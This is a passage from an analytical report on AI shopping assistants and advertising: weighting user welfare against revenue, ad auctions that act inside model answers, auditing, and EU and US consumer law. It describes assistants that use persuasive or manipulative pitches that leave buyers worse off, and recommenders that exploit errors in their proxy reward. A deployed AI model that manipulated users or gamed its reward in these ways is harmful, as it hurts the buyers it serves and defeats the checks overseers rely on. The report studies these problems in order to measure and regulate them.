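However, a weight of 0.43 does not stop harmful sales. Each sale of B earns the platform $10 and costs the buyer $15, so it adds 10 − 15*w* to the score, an amount that is positive whenever *w* is below 0.67. At a weight of 0.5, the assistant that only adds sales of B still scores higher than the neutral one, although every sale it adds leaves a buyer worse off. A platform could avoid this by refusing any change that lowers user surplus, however much income it brings in.

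Someone also has to choose how much weight to give the user's surplus. Heymann and colleagues in effect set the weight to one when they add the buyer's surplus to the seller's revenue. A company that cares only about profit would set it to zero, unless it expected unhappy users to leave.

### Measuring what buyers gained

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of surplus. Suppose the shop infers from its sales records that each buyer of B gained $5, when each lost $15. The persuasive assistant then appears to produce a surplus of $1,650, and the neutral one $1,700. The neutral assistant would score higher only if the weight on surplus were above 12.4, which no business would choose.

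Heymann and colleagues could calculate surplus exactly because they had invented the shoppers. A real shop has to rely on substitute measures, none of which captures surplus fully.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Products that buyers dislike enough to send back | Losses too small to be worth the trouble of a return |
| Regret surveys | Whether buyers would make the same purchase again | People who don't answer, and buyers who never hear of a better option |
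| Ratings some weeks later | Faults that appear in use | Faults that take longer to appear, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Preferences stated beforehand | Whether the product met the buyer's own criteria | Criteria that she didn't think of, or that the assistant's questions steered her towards |

Data on returns are the easiest to collect, but they can miss a steady loss. Suppose a product costs $100 and is worth $85 to each buyer. Returning it would gain her $15, but she keeps it if she values the time and effort at $20. The shop then sees no returns, although every buyer has lost $15. In 2023 Amazon began to mark some products as frequently returned, which can warn shoppers about the worst products but not about one that is slightly overpriced.

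YouTube has used surveys on a large scale. It said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and these predictions can guide every recommendation. But they are a proxy, and a recommender trained on them can learn to exploit their errors, as Meta's ad-writing model exploited errors in its reward model.

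Facebook has come closer to measuring the value of purchases. In 2018 it began letting people review businesses they had bought from through its ads. It said that if a business's reviews stayed poor, it would reduce the number of ads the business could run and eventually ban it. These buyers had received the product, so they knew much more than someone clicking on an ad. But the penalty applied to the whole business, so it would do little about pushy wording that sold a decent product to the wrong person.

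Stated preferences are useful for choosing what to recommend because they are available before anyone buys. In the study of Twitter feeds, ranking by what users said they wanted reduced anger, but mostly by removing views they disagreed with. A shopper's stated criteria are probably a better guide, since a recommender can check whether a vacuum cleaner fits under her sofa.

Whichever measure a shop picks, it should compare randomly chosen groups of shoppers who used different assistants. Suppose the shop surveys buyers a month later, and every buyer of B regrets the purchase while no buyer of A does. The regret rate would be 20% among buyers who used the neutral assistant, 20% with the matching one, 47% with the one that adds only sales of B, and 60% with the persuasive one. The last three assistants have the same conversion rate, so the shop could tell them apart from the survey but not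 from sales figures.

Training on survey answers is slower and noisier than training on clicks. If one buyer in ten responds, 1,000 shoppers produce only 10 to 15 answers, and these arrive a month later, while clicks arrive within seconds. A shop could reasonably keep training on faster signals and use the survey to decide which version to release.

### Auctions that count user satisfaction

When advertisers pay to influence an answer, the platform can count the answer's value to the user in the auction. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical food court assistant whose recommendations restaurants compete to shape. The platform chooses how strongly to promote each restaurant, from leaving it out entirely to using highly promotional language, and looks for the combination with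 the highest total value to advertisers and the user.

In one example, a user wants something spicy. A mild reply names a Thai restaurant and a Sichuan one, while a strong reply calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and warns that the user will regret missing it. Suppose the mild reply is worth $2 to the Thai restaurant and $4 to the user, and the strong one is worth $5 to the restaurant and nothing to the user. The mild reply wins because its combined value is $6 rather than $5, even though the restaurant would have paid more for the strong one. Each advertiser pays the cost that its influence imposes on the others, which removes most of its reason to exaggerate what that influence is worth.

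In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) sell advertisers influence inside the model. They identify the neurons, or small computing units, most associated with a brand and double those neurons' activity while the model writes. The more neurons an advertiser buys, the more its brand appears. When a user asked where to donate after a humanitarian crisis, the free option mentioned the Red Cross briefly. Amplifying 200 neurons added details and a link, and amplifying 700 moved the charity much closer to the start of the answer.

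Yun and colleagues set the prices to maximise revenue plus a weight times response quality, a goal of the same form as the shop's. Raising the weight improved the quality score and reduced revenue. The size of the reduction depended on how much the answers advertisers wanted differed from those that scored well. Revenue fell to zero in one setting, but in another it stayed high even when the quality score was high.

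In both auctions, however, a language model estimates how well an answer serves the user. Yun and colleagues have it rate answers for relevance and coherence, so a fluent answer that recommends the less effective charity could get the top score. Liu and colleagues use a model trained to predict what users like, and suggest that people check its judgements from time to time. Neither auction considers whether a purchase turned out well. Selling neurons also makes disclosure harder, because the payment can affect any sentence in the answer and leaves no separate ad to label.

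Simpler versions are already in commercial use. Meta has said that its ad auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of the desired action, then adds a score for the ad's quality. The score draws on signs such as people hiding the ad or wording that resembles clickbait. A platform can therefore take users' reactions into account and still make a lot of money. But people hide ads that annoy them, so an ad that misleads people without annoying them could still score well.

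### Keeping advertisers out of the answer

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* instead relies on keeping ads separate from the answer to protect the user. Its auction maximises the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, with no term for the user's benefit. The language model first writes a complete answer without ads. Advertisers then compete to place ads they submitted earlier into the gaps between sections, and the platform leaves the answer's sentences and their order unchanged.

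This arrangement has practical advantages. An ad usually stays the same for weeks, so the platform can check it for false claims before anyone sees it. The platform can also label each ad. Advertisers bid on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, without seeing the conversation. The auction needs little computing power, since a simulated one with 100,000 advertisers and 100 places took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

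The larger cost is probably lost influence. In the experiment with ebooks, sponsored books gained far more when the model argued for them than when they merely came first. Advertisers would presumably pay less for first place alone.

Separation can also fail without any ad entering the answer. Suppose a company trains its answering model on past conversations and rewards it for the advertising income that followed. Even if the model is never given an ad, it might learn to favour hotels over free campsites because conversations about hotels earn more. A promise of independence therefore has to cover the model's training as well as its input.

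### What an auditor needs to see

Recommendations vary so much by chance that an outside auditor needs a great many answers to tell whether an assistant's recommendations changed after a company started to advertise. Suppose an assistant normally names a certain phone in 20% of its answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each period, before and after the advertising began. Detecting a rise to 21% takes more than 25,000 from each. Even a clear rise might have a cause unrelated to the advertising, such as good reviews of a new version of the phone.

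An auditor with access to the system could do much better. To verify a claim of independence, the auditor would need:

- the instructions, documents and tool results that the answering model received, with a record of which ones somebody had paid for;
- the reward and training data for each version of the model, to check whether advertising income or sponsored sales affected them;
- a way to run the same questions through the consumer product with one advertiser's campaign switched on and off, so that nothing else differs;
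- records of which version answered which users, so that the company can't submit one model for inspection and deploy another.

For a shop's own assistant, the auditor would also need the profit margin on each product. The auditor could then swap the margins on two vacuum cleaners in a test copy of the assistant, retraining the copy if margins affect its reward, and check whether its advice shifts toward the model that now has the higher margin.

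Access on this scale exposes trade secrets and possibly private conversations, and an auditor whom the company pays may hesitate to offend it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits every year, and lets approved researchers request data from them. Those audits check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, which do not include keeping an assistant's answers independent of advertisers.

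Auditors also have to decide what to measure. Deldjoo and colleagues propose judging a generative recommender on five dimensions: relevance, fairness and safety, factual accuracy, variety, and compliance with the platform's policies. Their example is a traveller who wants an environmentally friendly European destination for under $500. One system suggests Copenhagen at $800 and describes it accurately, so it does well on factual accuracy but badly on relevance. Another suggests Berlin at $450 but adds an insulting comparison with "third-world cities", so it fails on fairness and safety.

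They also want evaluators to assess how generated text influences decisions, but none of the metrics they list measures persuasion. An evaluator could show some users the assistant's pitch and others a plain description of the same products, then use the difference in purchase rates as a persuasion score. This score wouldn't distinguish good influence from bad, because a truthful warning that a vacuum cleaner clogs also changes what people buy. The evaluator would need to pair it with a later measure of regret, or with the choices of people who had full information and time to think.

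Factual accuracy should be a condition of release, though Baidu's tests of its ad-writing model suggested that it may reduce sales. Accuracy checks would also miss a pitch that works against the user's interest but contains only true statements.

### What the law prohibits

Suppose Ana's shop labels the $350 vacuum cleaner as "Sponsored". The shop's assistant says nothing false, but it describes the cheaper model's faults in detail, mentions those of the expensive one only briefly, and tells her she wouldn't want her sister to notice the smell again. She buys the $350 model, though she would have chosen the cheaper one if she'd had a day to think.

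| Law | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Has applied since February 2025 | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| EU Digital Services Act | Has applied in full since February 2024 | Mostly not |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Possibly, if the assistant omits something important |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Possibly, depending on how courts read "manipulate" |
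| US ban on deceptive and unfair practices | In force | Possibly, because of the unlabelled text |
| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill introduced in 2026 | No, because Ana is an adult |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

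The remark about Ana's sister might count as a manipulative technique. The shop could not defend itself merely by showing that it never meant to distort her choice, because the effect is enough. But overspending by $150 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of a million customers, although it is unclear whether that would succeed. Under the Act's preamble, common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

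A separate ban, also with a requirement of significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It is a much better fit for an assistant that steers someone who is short of rent towards a payday lender than for Ana's case.

**The Digital Services Act.** Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. Consumer law largely governs sales pitches to consumers, so Article 25 may not cover many of those a recommender makes.

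Other parts of the DSA require platforms to label ads, identify who paid for them, and explain the main factors that determine recommendations. They also ban ads based on profiling minors or on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. If Ana's shop is large enough and she chooses that version, the assistant might lose access to what she said about her sister, but it could still play down the cheaper model. These rules also fit a public feed or marketplace better than a private chat, so it is uncertain how far they cover generated replies.

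**Consumer law.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the strongest current EU law for this case. As the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it covers misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. If the assistant left out a serious fault in the $350 model, Ana would have a good argument. If it mentioned every important fault but emphasised the rival's, her case would be weaker. Either way, EU shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though this helps Ana only if she changes her mind in time.

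The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace this directive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Article 10 would ban every business that sells to consumers online, including shops that the DSA leaves out, from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". In cross-border cases that the Commission handles itself, fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

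The proposal also lists ten design tricks that would always be illegal. One, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), is falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. A list like this is easy to enforce against a fixed web page, but a generative assistant can apply the same pressure in new words each time. The remark about Ana's sister resembles none of the familiar tricks, so it would fall under the general ban. A court would then have to decide whether a generated sentence is part of an interface and what "manipulate" means, and the hidden-influence and indifference definitions could lead to different verdicts.

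Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications. Continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so consumer law could cover a companion app that delays users who try to say goodbye, even if they buy nothing. A person could also count as vulnerable because of her circumstances, not only her age or a disability. But the circumstances must be serious enough to impair her judgement, and Ana's embarrassment would hardly qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour.

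The Commission's analysis had favoured a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed article on such ads covers only minors and sensitive data. The lack of a general ban matters more for generative recommenders than most of what the proposal contains, because a system that adapts to each person can detect when an adult is vulnerable without using sensitive data.

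Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also objects to how the proposal treats addictive features, which include some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered making "off" the default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to click past. Her fear is reasonable, given how little effect labels had in the experiments with shoppers.

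Businesses have the opposite complaint. In DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026), industry groups pointed out that the Commission's internal review board had found the evidence for new rules not robust enough. The board gave that opinion in October 2024, on an earlier review of existing law. The Commission has since estimated that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time.

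**US law.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Under its 2015 policy on disguised advertising, a promotional message is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. The label on the $350 vacuum cleaner seems to satisfy this rule. But the sponsor's money also shaped the description of the $200 model, which carries no label, and Ana would probably read that description as impartial. An FTC lawyer could plausibly call it a disguised ad. The argument is weaker if no sponsor paid and the shop earns more on one product, since shoppers know that shops want to sell them things.

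The FTC can also act against unfair practices without showing deception. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so this test fits recommenders better than the AI Act's threshold does. The shop would reply that Ana could reasonably have avoided the loss by reading a few reviews.

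Congress has concentrated on children. In 2026, Ji and colleagues report, Senator Edward Markey asked seven AI companies what safeguards they apply to advertising. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would forbid chatbots to show ads to minors. A ban avoids disputes over which pitches are manipulative, but a company can apply it only if it can tell who is a minor. OpenAI says it already follows such a rule, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, Markey would have to reintroduce it.
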